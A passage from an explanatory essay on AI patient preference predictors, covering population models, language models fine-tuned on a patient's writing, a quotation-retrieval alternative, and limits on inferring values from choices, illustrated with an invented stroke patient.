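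That evidence is suggestive at best, because it concerns personality traits rather than treatment preferences. To learn which likes are associated with refusing dialysis, developers would need data on both the likes and the dialysis decisions of a large group of people. Health records have an advantage over surveys because they contain decisions by people who were actually ill. But they overrepresent people who have needed a lot of care, and a patient who was healthy until a car accident may have made no comparable decision.

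### The Swiss models of 2025

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Georg Starke and colleagues built the first population predictor trained with machine learning. Like Vilpert and colleagues, they used data from the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, in this case to predict whether each of 1,811 Swiss participants would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped.

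The team compared several machine-learning techniques and trained three models for different circumstances. The demographic model is for patients a hospital knows very little about. The clinical model also uses facts that an electronic health record would probably contain, and the personalized model uses richer information about the person's preferences. The researchers tested the models with fivefold cross-validation. They divided the participants into five groups, trained a model on four of them, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test, so no model was tested on answers used to train it.

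The best average accuracy was 70.6% (standard deviation 1.3 points), and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners. In *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a Code & Cure podcast episode about the study, an AI researcher and an emergency doctor give approximate figures for the partners and two of the models.

| Who or what predicted | Information used | Correct predictions |
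|---|---|---|
| Partners | What they knew of the person | About 58% |
| Demographic model | Age, sex, marital status, children, place of residence and similar facts | Above 60% |
| Clinical model | The same, plus illnesses, smoking, body mass index, vaccinations and medical visits | More than the partners |
| Personalized model | All of this, plus values and personality, such as the importance of not being a burden, frequency of prayer, and loneliness | Above 70% |

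On these figures, everything the team knew about people's health, values and personality raised accuracy by roughly ten points at most over the demographic facts. Code & Cure's hosts add that demographic facts were the strongest predictors, which surprised them. It is odd that someone's age predicts their wishes about dying better than what they say matters to them. This may be partly because people's answers about values are so similar that they do little to help a model tell people apart. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 members of couples in the same survey, and more than 90% of them rated being able to communicate and to feed themselves as important or very important at the end of life.

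The personalized model also requires patients to have answered a questionnaire about their values before losing capacity. Anyone who can answer questions about dying alone can also be asked whether they want CPR, and a direct answer would be better than a prediction that is 70% accurate. The model would be more useful for treatments nobody asked about, but Starke and colleagues tested it only on CPR. The demographic and clinical models are less accurate but could help with patients who never answered the questionnaire.

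For comparison with the 70.6%, a program that answered "yes" for everybody would be right about six times in ten, because 58.6% and 63.3% of people wanted resuscitation in the two analyses of the same survey by Vilpert's and Meier's teams. The partners appear to have been right less often than such a program, and less often than the surrogates in the earlier studies, who averaged 68%.

The partners probably scored low because the questionnaire let them answer that they had no idea, and the podcast's hosts say that many did. In Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues' sample, 27.3% of people gave a wrong answer about their partner's wishes on CPR. If 58% were right and 27% were wrong, the other 15% had no idea. Partners who gave an answer would then have been right about 68% of the time (58 out of 85), less than three points behind the best model. This calculation is rough because the two percentages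 come from different samples (about 800 of Starke's participants had a partner who also took part, while Meier's team studied 667 people). Still, it suggests that much of the models' lead came from always giving an answer.

Whether "no idea" should count as a mistake depends on how the answer will be used. A husband who has no idea can't tell the doctors what to do, but he is less likely to mislead them than one who is confident and wrong. In the same sample, more than 80% of people believed they knew their partner's treatment wishes rather well or very well. These people were more accurate than the rest but still made many errors. The podcast's hosts sensibly conclude that couples should talk more, but in the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed, surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient predicted no better than those who had not.

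Choices about CPR are also convenient to predict, because the answer is only yes or no and the survey question did not specify the person's state of health at the time. A doctor in intensive care faces a series of more detailed decisions as the prognosis changes. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, observe that no hospital has adopted a preference predictor in the 18 years since the first was proposed. They blame the design of the predictors, which they think imitate advance directives by inferring a few general preferences and applying them in every setting. Their criticism fits the Swiss models well. Mrs. Petrie's doctors could know that she would probably have wanted CPR when she was healthy without knowing whether she would want a tracheostomy now, or whether she would still want one if she had not improved in three weeks.

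### Patients who differ from their group

A population predictor gives the same answer for everyone with the same recorded traits. Suppose the invented model is exactly right about 100 widows of Mrs. Petrie's age who sometimes pray, so that 35 would accept the tracheostomy and 65 would refuse. If doctors follow the more probable answer, they will withhold the operation from all 100 and be wrong about 35 of them. Surveying another million people would not help, since the model already has the proportions right. The only remedy is to record something that distinguishes the women who would accept from those who would refuse.

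Sometimes researchers can find such a fact. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues found in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (2023) that only 9.3% of people in the Swiss survey correctly judged a 70-year-old's chance of surviving to leave the hospital after receiving CPR outside it. Those who judged it correctly were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR. A predictor that doesn't record what people know about CPR survival will make the same prediction for a retired nurse and for someone who knows CPR only from television, if they are otherwise alike.

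Most of the people whose answers were used to train the Swiss models were mistaken about how well CPR works, so even a model that predicted those answers perfectly could be a poor guide to what a patient would choose if properly informed.

Two methods can be equally accurate but wrong about different patients. In one American survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The 2007 rule predicts refusal for every patient in that condition, so it is wrong about everyone who would want to be kept alive. Relatives often attribute their own wishes to the patient, but a brother who knows that his sister's faith forbids giving up on life will probably predict her choice correctly. The statistical method is therefore riskiest for patients with unusual convictions.

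Shalowitz and colleagues reply that their method does not assume that all members of a group think alike. It uses only the traits that the data link to preferences, and gives each as much weight as the data support. They also expect better surveys to identify many of the people whose preferences the 2007 rule predicts wrongly. Both points are fair, and asking about religion would probably identify some of the people who want treatment in a permanent coma. However, many of the facts that set a patient apart are particular to that patient's life and would never appear on a questionnaire, such as having nursed a mother who resented all help. Wilkinson and colleagues note that some critics object even to correct predictions of this kind, because they do not rest on the patient's own reasons.

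Earp and colleagues call the Swiss work a "P4-like prototype" because it resembles the personal predictor they proposed. The personalized model still learns what each answer means from the whole sample, although it uses more facts about each individual, and with enough questions hardly any two patients would have identical answers. If Mrs. Petrie had marked "not being a burden" as very important, the model would have based its prediction on what other people with similar answers wanted, whether she was thinking of machines, money or her children having to wash her. Her letter to her sister might show which she meant, but this kind of model cannot take a letter as input.

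## Training a language model on what the patient wrote

A personal predictor, a language model trained further on one patient's writing and records, could take Mrs. Petrie's letter as input. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, which proposed the idea, opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman who suffered severe brain damage when her heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue artificial feeding. Even if a population predictor showed that most young women like her would refuse it, a model trained on S's own writing might predict that she would want it to continue.

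### What goes in

Developers could train the model on the patient's emails, social media posts, health records, purchase and browsing histories, and transcripts of conversations with doctors. They would first have to convert everything to text, including a refused operation or a Facebook "like". If the patient has already lost capacity, relatives could say what they think the patient would want. In other versions, patients would answer questions or make test choices beforehand, and one of these versions would start from a model already trained on population surveys.

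Patients could also keep things out. Someone might exclude posts more than ten years old, for example, because they no longer hold those views.

### What fine-tuning changes

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given "I would hate to be", it assigns a probability to every token that might follow. During the original training, on a huge collection of books, articles and web pages, a program compares these probabilities with the token that really came next. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the real token slightly more probable. In mathematical terms, training reduces the sum

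L = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it on the basis of the tokens before it. The sum is small when the model gave high probabilities to what people actually wrote.

Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The 2024 article describes it as exposing the last few layers of the network to the patient's texts, so that the model keeps its general command of language but its output shifts toward the patient's. These invented figures show the kind of shift that Mrs. Petrie's writing might cause:

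| Next word after "I would hate to be" | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| late | 9% | 3% |
| alone | 7% | 5% |
| a (as in "a burden") | 6% | 11% |
| dependent | 1% | 12% |

Whatever the model learns about Mrs. Petrie's values during fine-tuning is spread through its weights. No entry there records that she values independence, so nobody can look it up.

To give medically relevant texts more weight, developers would go through them more often during training. Each pass is an epoch.

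### Questioning the "digital psychological twin"

A doctor or relative would describe the patient's condition to the finished model and ask which treatment the patient would want. The article calls such a model a "digital psychological twin" because it should respond as the patient would, even to situations the patient never wrote about. A population predictor is most accurate on the medical cases in its survey, but the article argues that a language model is more likely to pick up the underlying structure of a person's preferences and apply it to other cases. With enough text, it also wouldn't matter if the patient was quite unlike other people of the same age and background.

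The evidence for this was indirect. A model fine-tuned on the academic writing of three of the people who made the proposal seemed to adopt their style and ways of arguing. Another team had trained a model on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and its answers to new questions convincingly resembled his. Other language models had predicted people's film ratings and survey answers. The article concedes that it is "no small leap" from film ratings to decisions about life and death. In April 2026 Earp and colleagues were still working on a prototype and had not formally tested one.

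Dennett is also unusually easy to imitate because he spent decades publishing his opinions, and his reasons for them, on the subjects people would ask the model about, while few patients have written even a paragraph about ventilators.

### Imitating a writer and predicting a choice

According to the proposal, language models are built for prediction, so with good enough data they should be able to predict medical preferences too. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, calls this inference absurd. Models of the atmosphere are also built for prediction, but no amount of data would enable one to predict whether a patient wants dialysis. Sharadin sees no reason why training a model to predict the next token should produce a system that can predict medical choices, even after fine-tuning.

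Earp and colleagues reply that language models already infer other kinds of preferences well, and that only experiments can show whether this ability carries over to medicine. The comparison with the atmosphere seems too strong, because a climate model cannot take a question about dialysis as input. People often write about medical choices, and to predict how a patient's email will continue after "I told the surgeon that I", a language model needs some information about what that patient would tell a surgeon.

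But Sharadin is right that the tasks differ, because fine-tuning trains the model to predict what the patient would *write*. A man who tells everyone by email that he can cope with anything may choose differently when alone with his doctor.

Sharadin's other technical objection is that a language model's output can change with the politeness, punctuation and word choice of the question. In one study, models gave less accurate information when the question suggested that the user was uneducated. Wording that works for one model may fail for another, and fine-tuning can itself change which wording works. This is a particular problem for a personal predictor, because every patient would have a separately fine-tuned model. A hospital could test its standard question on a hundred patients' models and still not know whether it works for Mrs. Petrie's.

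Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, add that nobody would rely on a human surrogate whose view on life support changed with the doctor's phrasing. Earp and colleagues answer that people are sensitive to phrasing too, and that developers can reduce the problem by combining the answers to many versions of a question and training the staff who ask it. Combining answers would at least show how much they vary. If Mrs. Petrie's model predicted that she would refuse the operation for half of the wordings and accept it for the rest, her children should know that. A model can also give the same wrong answer to every version, so consistency is only a minimum requirement.

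Even with the wording settled, developers would have to decide which emails and platforms to include and which of several designs to build. Sharadin expects these choices to produce different predictions for the same patient and sees no principled way for a hospital to choose among them.

Sharadin considers a moral objection more serious than these. A system trained only to predict accurately could learn to make people easier to predict, as recommendation systems on video platforms may do by changing what their users like. The objection is weak in Mrs. Petrie's case, since no system can change the preferences of an unconscious woman. It matters more when the model fills in an advance directive for someone who still has capacity to correct and approve it, a use that two other critics suggested and Earp and colleagues welcome. Many people would probably sign a plausible draft on a subject they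 would rather not think about, and their signatures would make the predictions look correct.

### Falling back on the common view

Starke and Jox worry most that even a fine-tuned model may give the answer most common in its original training data. It could word this answer in the patient's favorite phrases, which would make it persuasive even if the patient held the opposite view.

Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem that developers can address. How strongly a model reflects the patient's texts depends on how many layers the developers update and for how many epochs. Adjusting these settings helps only if the texts contain something relevant to the question. If Mrs. Petrie's emails are about her garden and her grandchildren, further training on them will make the model sound more like her but won't help it predict whether she would want a tracheostomy. A model will probably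 learn a person's style long before it learns their views on life support, because everything they write reflects their style and very little of it concerns life support.

Developers could check for this failure by asking many patients' models and the original model the same question. If the answers hardly varied even though the patients disagreed, training on the patients' writing would have changed little except the style of the answers.

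Earp and colleagues point out the irony that Starke and Jox later helped build the Swiss predictor. But that system learned from survey answers and did not generate text in anyone's voice, so its results don't establish whether a fine-tuned language model would fall back in this way.

### Staged posts and private messages

Several critics doubt that online writing shows what people really want. Rahimzadeh, to whom Earp and colleagues reply, observes that many people post only the version of their life they want others to see. In *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) imagine a patient, Ms. P, who is on a ventilator with failing kidneys. The algorithm recommends dialysis, but her family struggles to see how three-year-old Facebook posts apply, especially since she liked to appear happy to her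 friends. They may also have watched her quality of life decline in ways she never posted about.

Earp and colleagues reply that developers can use other data instead. They also cite evidence that some people express their "true self" more easily online and tend to post more often and more emotionally, so developers might be able to tell whose posts to trust. They add that people also present themselves selectively in advance care planning, for instance by stressing family and faith over their wish for personal freedom. This is a fair point, but people in a planning conversation know what it is for, while people who post cheerful holiday pictures don't know that the pictures might one day be used as evidence of whether they would want dialysis.

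Sincere writing can also mislead. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues describe a person whose posts consistently suggest that they would rather be dead than live with a serious spinal cord injury. Many people with such injuries find their lives better than they had expected, and a model that accurately learned the views in the posts would repeat the mistaken forecast. Advance directives have the same weakness, although a doctor who helps a patient write one has a chance to correct the mistake.

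Private messages are less staged, but the patient wrote them to particular people for other purposes. Another critic, Berger, asks who should have access to them and whether better decisions justify searching so deeply. Earp and colleagues would ideally get the patient's permission in advance, and they note that a hospital could run the model on its own computers so that no data left the building. For cases where the patient never gave permission, the 2024 article lists four options without choosing among them: getting permission from a surrogate, using only public material, going ahead without permission, or not using the system.

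Restricting a model to public writing reduces the privacy problem but worsens the authenticity problem, because public writing is the most staged part of what a person wrote. Patients could give advance permission to use their private writing, but anyone doing so is already thinking about incapacity and could write a directive at the same time. Keeping the data inside the hospital prevents leaks to a technology company, but friends whose confidences appear in the patient's messages still haven't agreed to their use.

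### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personal predictor fails whatever the patient's records contain. The predictor is meant to be accurate and to base its predictions on the patient's own beliefs, values and commitments. According to Marchegiani, a fine-tuned model can do both only if the records contain evidence that bears directly on the decision, such as remarks about treatment, risk or relevant religious beliefs.

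Marchegiani describes a case in which a patient's messages bear directly on the decision. Alice is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralyzed if life support saved her. A month earlier, in a long chat with a close friend about a right-to-die case, she wrote that she could think of nothing worse than being paralyzed, brain-damaged and "hooked to a machine". A model trained on her messages predicts that she would refuse life support. The prediction is right but unnecessary, because anyone who read the chat would reach the same conclusion. They would also learn that the remark was recent, that she made it to someone she trusted, and that she wasn't joking. Marchegiani argues that fine-tuning removes this context. Training for extra epochs on important texts would not solve the problem, because if developers already know which texts are important, the family can read them.

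Suppose Alice never wrote anything relevant. The model would still produce an answer, but could base it only on patterns in its original training data. For example, people who order Chinese food and watch horror films might tend to refuse life support, and Alice does both. The prediction might be correct, but it would depend on what other people want, as a population predictor's would, and the personal version was supposed to avoid this. A family shown a population predictor's output knows that it is a statistic, whereas Alice's parents might read "please just let me go" in their daughter's style. Marchegiani notes that a second model could rephrase the output neutrally. This would make it less distressing, but the prediction would still depend on what other people want.

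Families could not easily tell these situations apart. Methods for tracing a model's output back to particular training texts either need enormous computing power or fail when the model paraphrases. Earp and colleagues imagine a model that supports its prediction by citing a man's June 1990 email, in which he wrote that he would never want to live unable to communicate, as a friend's father did after a stroke. Such an email would be useful evidence, but language models sometimes invent sources. Someone would have to search the man's mailbox for it, which is what Marchegiani recommends doing in the first place.

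Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. In another version of the story, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralyzed people, and she repeated this view in many messages and posts. Recently she told a close friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she kept expressing it to her family because she feared their judgment. A fine-tuned model would tend to reproduce the view that appears most often. Giving private messages more weight would not help, since she expressed both views in private messages around the same time.

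Part of this danger comes from how developers prepare the data. They could put the date and recipient at the top of each message before training, and the model might then learn that Alice writes differently to her friend than to her mother. Someone would still have to choose which date and recipient to give the model when using it to predict what Alice would want.

### A system that quotes the patient

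Marchegiani's alternative is the Patient Preference Retriever, a search system that shows the family what the patient wrote and leaves the conclusion to them. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Staff collect the patient's records, and software divides them into short passages, each labeled with its date and source.
2. A model turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, even if they have no words in common.
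3. A clinician enters the medical question, and a language model rewrites it as two opposing statements, such as "I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage" and "I do not want to be kept alive with severe brain damage".
4. The system turns both statements into vectors and finds the passages closest to each.
5. The family and doctors see these passages word for word, sorted into evidence for and against treatment, with links to the originals.

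In the sample output for Alice, the evidence against treatment includes a July 2021 email telling her sister that living "hooked up to machines" was not living. The evidence for treatment includes a message she wrote to her partner during an illness scare, saying she didn't want to leave her children alone. If Alice had written nothing relevant, the system might return nothing or some unrelated passages, but it would not make up an answer.

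Marchegiani acknowledges that the retriever can miss relevant passages and that it exposes more private information than a predictor does. A word-for-word quotation might reveal an affair, the patient's sexual orientation or other people's secrets to the family. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could check the passages first. When the evidence is mixed, the family still has to weigh it. Marchegiani considers this a strength because a single answer would hide the conflicting evidence, but a family that has already been arguing may find it less helpful.

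### Many weak clues

Evidence comes in degrees, and many pieces of weak evidence can together be strong, but the dilemma divides records only into those that bear directly on the decision and those that don't.

The invented population model gave Mrs. Petrie a 35% chance of accepting the tracheostomy, which means odds of 35 to 65, or about 0.54. Suppose her emails contain eight small clues, each 1.5 times as common among people who would accept as among people who would refuse. For example, she let a neighbor do her shopping after she broke her wrist and enjoyed the company, and she got used to a hearing aid she had sworn never to wear. If the clues are independent of each other, each one multiplies the odds by 1.5:

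0.54 × 1.5⁸ ≈ 13.8

These odds amount to a probability of about 93%. A single email would have raised it only from 35% to 45%, so nobody reading just one would have noticed anything important. The 93% figure assumes that the eight emails are independent evidence. If they all came from the same cheerful month, together they might be worth little more than one, and the right figure would be close to 45%.

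A retriever would probably miss most of these clues, because an email about shopping is far in meaning from "I want a tracheostomy". The records could therefore support a confident prediction about this patient even if no single passage is worth quoting.

Marchegiani could reply that the figure of 1.5 has to come from data about other people, so the calculation is really a population predictor. But interpreting almost any evidence requires some knowledge of other people. The retriever's sample output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life support, and her remark that faith is a big part of her life as evidence for it. Neither is about life support, and they are relevant only because of what donors and religious people tend to want.

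There is still good reason to treat some clues differently. Mrs. Petrie's enjoyment of her neighbor's help shows how she feels about depending on someone, and she might have mentioned it herself when explaining her choice. A taste for horror films has no such connection to the decision, even if it predicts her choice well. Funer and Hempeler would rank even the better clues below a wish that the patient had deliberately formed and expressed.

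The arithmetic shows that weak clues can add up, but fine-tuning may not combine them correctly. Training rewards a model for predicting Mrs. Petrie's words, and the model could become very good at this while giving her eight clues the wrong weight or none at all. Marchegiani accepts in a note that how accurate a personal predictor is without direct evidence is an open empirical question, and asks researchers to compare it with the retriever as well as with human surrogates. Marchegiani thinks the predictor would probably need to be more accurate by a significant margin to make up for its lack of transparency.

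A system that combines the two approaches might avoid the worst problems of each. It could search broadly, for example for every passage about accepting help. A language model could then list those passages and estimate a probability from them. Mrs. Petrie's children could check each quotation against the original and discard any that the system had misread. The dilemma has much less force against this design because the family would see both the evidence and the inference.

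### The letter in both systems

Mrs. Petrie posted the letter to her sister, who now has it. Neither system can use it unless the sister agrees and somebody scans it.

Suppose the personal predictor's developers collect 400,000 words of Mrs. Petrie's writing. Her sentence about dependence is only about ten words long, so it will hardly affect the weights unless the developers notice it and give the letter extra epochs. If a doctor then describes the tracheostomy and asks what she would want, the model might output that she would hate to depend on a machine and would refuse. The hatred of dependence could have come from the letter, but "on a machine" did not. The model presumably added those words because its original training data contain many sentences about people who don't want machines to keep them alive. Her children, who are trying to find out what she meant by "dependent", could easily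 mistake this guess for her own explanation.

The retriever would search for passages close in meaning to accepting or refusing a tracheostomy. It would probably find anything she wrote about her fear of surgery and list it as evidence against the operation, without indicating whether she thought the fear was reasonable. It might also find the sentence about dependence and show it with its date and the surrounding lines. Those lines would give her children a good idea of what she dreaded if, for example, she had just described a cousin whose daughters had to wash her. If the lines were about something unrelated, such as the weather, the children would not learn what she meant, but the retriever would not have added anything to her words.

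The daughter remembers Mrs. Petrie saying that she hoped to be less proud when she needed care. Neither system would find this remark, because Mrs. Petrie only said it aloud. The daughter could supply it as training data under the 2024 proposal, or she could tell her brother directly.

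## Teaching a model by questioning the patient beforehand

Mrs. Petrie's letter is hard to interpret because nobody asked her what she meant by "dependent" while she could still answer. A personal predictor need not rely on what a patient happened to write, because developers can question people who have capacity about their lives, their priorities or a series of imagined illnesses. A language model then predicts from their answers what they would choose in a situation they were not asked about.

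That last step distinguishes the method from an advance directive, which covers only the treatments it mentions. The answers usually go into the model's prompt, the text it reads before responding, so a hospital can use the same model for every patient without fine-tuning it. People also know what their answers are for, whereas someone posting holiday pictures doesn't expect them to inform medical decisions. The method largely avoids the dilemma that Marchegiani poses for systems trained on old emails, because answers about illness are relevant to medical decisions, even if they don't settle the current one.

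### A thousand people and their simulations

The largest test of the idea had little to do with medicine. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and their views on society, and asked follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Participants also filled in questionnaires and played games for real money, then did both again two weeks later.

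For the current version of the paper, the team gave each transcript to the language model Claude Opus 5.5 and told it to imitate the person. After removing questions that overlapped with the interview, they compared the model's output with the person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family.

| Basis for predicting a person's answers | Share correct |
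|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting from demographic facts was barely better than guessing the most common answer, while an interview added about nine points. The last row shows roughly the highest score any predictor could achieve, since people did not always answer consistently.

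The results also bear on Starke and Jox's worry that a personal model would fall back on the common view. For 200 participants, the team compared each simulation with a generic one given no information about the person. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic version 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Those based on the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic version 64% of the time and with the real person 73%. The added answers made the simulations less generic and more like the individual, at least on social attitudes.

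Accuracy depended little on how participants spoke. When the researchers replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which removed each person's way of speaking, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Randomly deleting 80% of each transcript reduced it to 67.1%, so a much shorter interview might work nearly as well. In their interviews, participants stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

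The simulations did much worse at predicting choices in games where participants decided how much money to share with, or entrust to, another person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions were off by 0.27 on average when the simulations had only demographic facts and by 0.29 when they had the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values turn into behavior when something is at stake.

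Deciding how to share money is very different from deciding whether to accept surgery, but the result is still a reason for caution about using interviews to predict what a frightened patient would choose. It matters less for a proxy meant to represent the patient's values, because the interviews did help predict attitudes and personality.

### The additive model of choice

Researchers who study medical choices often ask more structured questions. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between two treatments that differ in a few features, such as survival, side effects and cost. The usual analysis assumes that a person gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

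V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

V is the value of an option to that person. Each x is the amount of one feature, such as years of life, and each w is the personal weight on that feature. The probability of choosing option A over option B is then

p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B)))

The population predictor used this same curve, but its x's described the patient and its weights came from the whole population. Here the x's describe the outcomes of treatment, and the weights are specific to one person.

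Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested whether GPT-4 could learn someone's preferences from examples of their treatment choices. They used the answers of people with a history of cancer to generate 50 artificial patients, each of whom answered 48 questions about which treatment they would choose. The treatments differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost to the patient. GPT-4 predicted 20 of each patient's answers from the other 28, with an accuracy of 70.5%. Its accuracy was 69.9% when the researchers picked the 28 examples at random.

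With five examples, accuracy was 53%, barely better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. Ten examples raised it to 64%, and further examples added little. GPT-4 also did better when the treatments differed more noticeably, although families are more likely to need help when the choice is close.

A follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, produced higher scores from fewer questions. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 605 artificial patients choosing between donor kidneys that differed in how long they would work normally, how long they would work poorly, and how soon the transplant could take place. GPT-4 predicted a patient's remaining choice correctly 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice, 78.2% after three and 80.0% after five. One choice can't show how much a patient values each of the three features, so most of this accuracy presumably came from preferences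 that nearly everyone shares, such as wanting a kidney to last.

A more serious limitation is that the kidney patients' choices came from a statistical model fitted to real answers, with weights that varied from patient to patient. Each simulated patient therefore followed a fixed rule with some random variation, and none of them panicked, misread the question or changed their mind after a bad night. The study is good evidence that GPT-4 can learn such a rule, but it provides no evidence that real patients follow one.

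Ordinary statistics may be better at learning a patient's preferences from example answers. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) examines moral choices about which patient should receive a donated kidney. Putting a person's example answers in the prompt did not reliably make language models match that person's preferences, whereas a simple model fitted to the same 20 examples was right about 82% of the time. A language model is more useful for answers that aren't numbers, such as an explanation of why someone would refuse.

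### Two sets of weights for the same answers

Suppose that Mrs. Petrie had answered a short questionnaire a year before her stroke. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out her fear of surgery and give refusing treatment a value of 0. Here are two invented accounts of what she cares about:

| Feature | Weight if she mainly dreads machines | Weight if she mainly dreads personal care |
|---|---|---|
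| Each extra year of life | +1 | +1 |
| Staying on a ventilator for good | −6 | −1 |
| Needing help with washing for good | −1 | −6 |

The questionnaire contained three cases, and she said whether she would accept treatment in each. The last row shows the decision her children now face, assuming the tracheostomy would give her four more years and she would soon come off the ventilator.

| Case | Value if she dreads machines | Value if she dreads personal care | Her answer |
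|---|---|---|---|
| Four more years, with neither burden | +4 | +4 | Accept |
| Four more years, on a ventilator and needing help | −3 | −3 | Refuse |
| Ten more years, on a ventilator and needing help | +3 | +3 | Accept |
| Tracheostomy: four more years, off the ventilator but needing help | +3 | −2 | Unknown |

Both accounts fit her three answers equally well, because the questionnaire always combined the ventilator with the need for help. But the formula gives a 95% chance that she would accept the tracheostomy if she dreads machines and a 12% chance if she dreads personal care. A program that happened to settle on one set of weights would report a confident prediction, and nothing in her answers would show that it was a guess.

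Asking whether she would accept four years on a ventilator at home while still able to wash herself would have distinguished the two accounts, because the first predicts refusal (−2) and the second acceptance (+3). During the interview, software could find sets of weights that fit the answers so far and ask a question for which they predict different answers. Once she is unconscious, it can only report that both accounts remain possible.

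### Values and mistakes

Suppose she had refused nearly every operation in a longer questionnaire, and a weight of −8 for surgery best fitted her answers. She may mind surgery that much, or she may have no considered objection to it but be so afraid when asked that she answers as if the weight were −8. Both explanations predict the same answer to every question about every operation, so more questions of this kind could not show which is right.

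Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person with two components. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into behavior, and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, a complete account of what the person does in each situation:

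p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can always be chosen that produces the observed behavior whatever the person wants. More data cannot help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows everything the person would do.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the facts, does not help either. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any sensible account of Mrs. Petrie's wants and errors can be reversed, so that she wants the exact opposite and always gets things exactly backward. The reversed account fits her behavior just as well and takes hardly any more code, because it only adds two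 minus signs. An account in which she wants nothing and simply behaves as she does is close to the simplest possible. They argue, without a strict proof, that a sensible account is more complicated than that one because real human biases take so much information to describe.

Nobody would believe that Mrs. Petrie wants the opposite of everything she chooses. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, people can rule this out because they share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. Such beliefs can't come from observing behavior alone. Their result doesn't make it hopeless to infer a patient's values, but developers have to build in some assumptions and should know which ones.

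The additive model already treats departures from a person's values as random noise, which is more likely to affect close decisions than clear ones. But a fear that a patient feels whenever someone mentions an operation is not random, so the model counts it as one of her values. If the needle patient from the earlier example refused a dozen injections, the model would infer with high confidence that avoiding needles was one of her strongest values, even if she had regretted every refusal.

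How much this matters depends on what the proxy is supposed to find. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the theorem, compares preferences with theories in physics. If two physical theories make identical predictions, scientists can use either. But if two different sets of preferences predict identical behavior, someone acting on the person's behalf still needs to know which to satisfy. A proxy that only had to predict Mrs. Petrie's choice would not need to distinguish between the two explanations of the −8, because both predict refusal. The proxy that Earp and colleagues want would need to, because it is meant to serve her values and set aside irrational fear.

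The best remedy is to ask patients what they think of their choices as well as what they would choose. If Mrs. Petrie had written, "I'd say no, but only because I'm a coward about operations, and I hope somebody would talk me round," her children would have good reason to discount the fear. This also depends on people being roughly right about which of their choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such judgments can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Phillips and Wendler's rule that a fear is a lapse if the patient disowned it relies on the same assumption, which seems reasonable.

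### A proxy that people can correct

Patients can comment on a proxy's reasoning only if they see it while they still have capacity. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) presents ACPAgent, a prototype built for this with the language model GPT-4o. Fifteen people aged 40 and over tried it in workshops in Singapore. They selected the daily activities and goals of care that mattered to them, and rated from 1 to 10 how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life.

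Participants then read five scenarios about CPR, which ranged from a treatable infection, through incurable cancer and life in a nursing home, to the last weeks of life with relatives in disagreement. For each scenario, they decided whether they would want CPR and gave their reasons before seeing ACPAgent's recommendation and reasoning. They then said whether they agreed and told it what it had missed. The researchers put this feedback into the prompt for the next scenario, but ACPAgent used only the most recent round.

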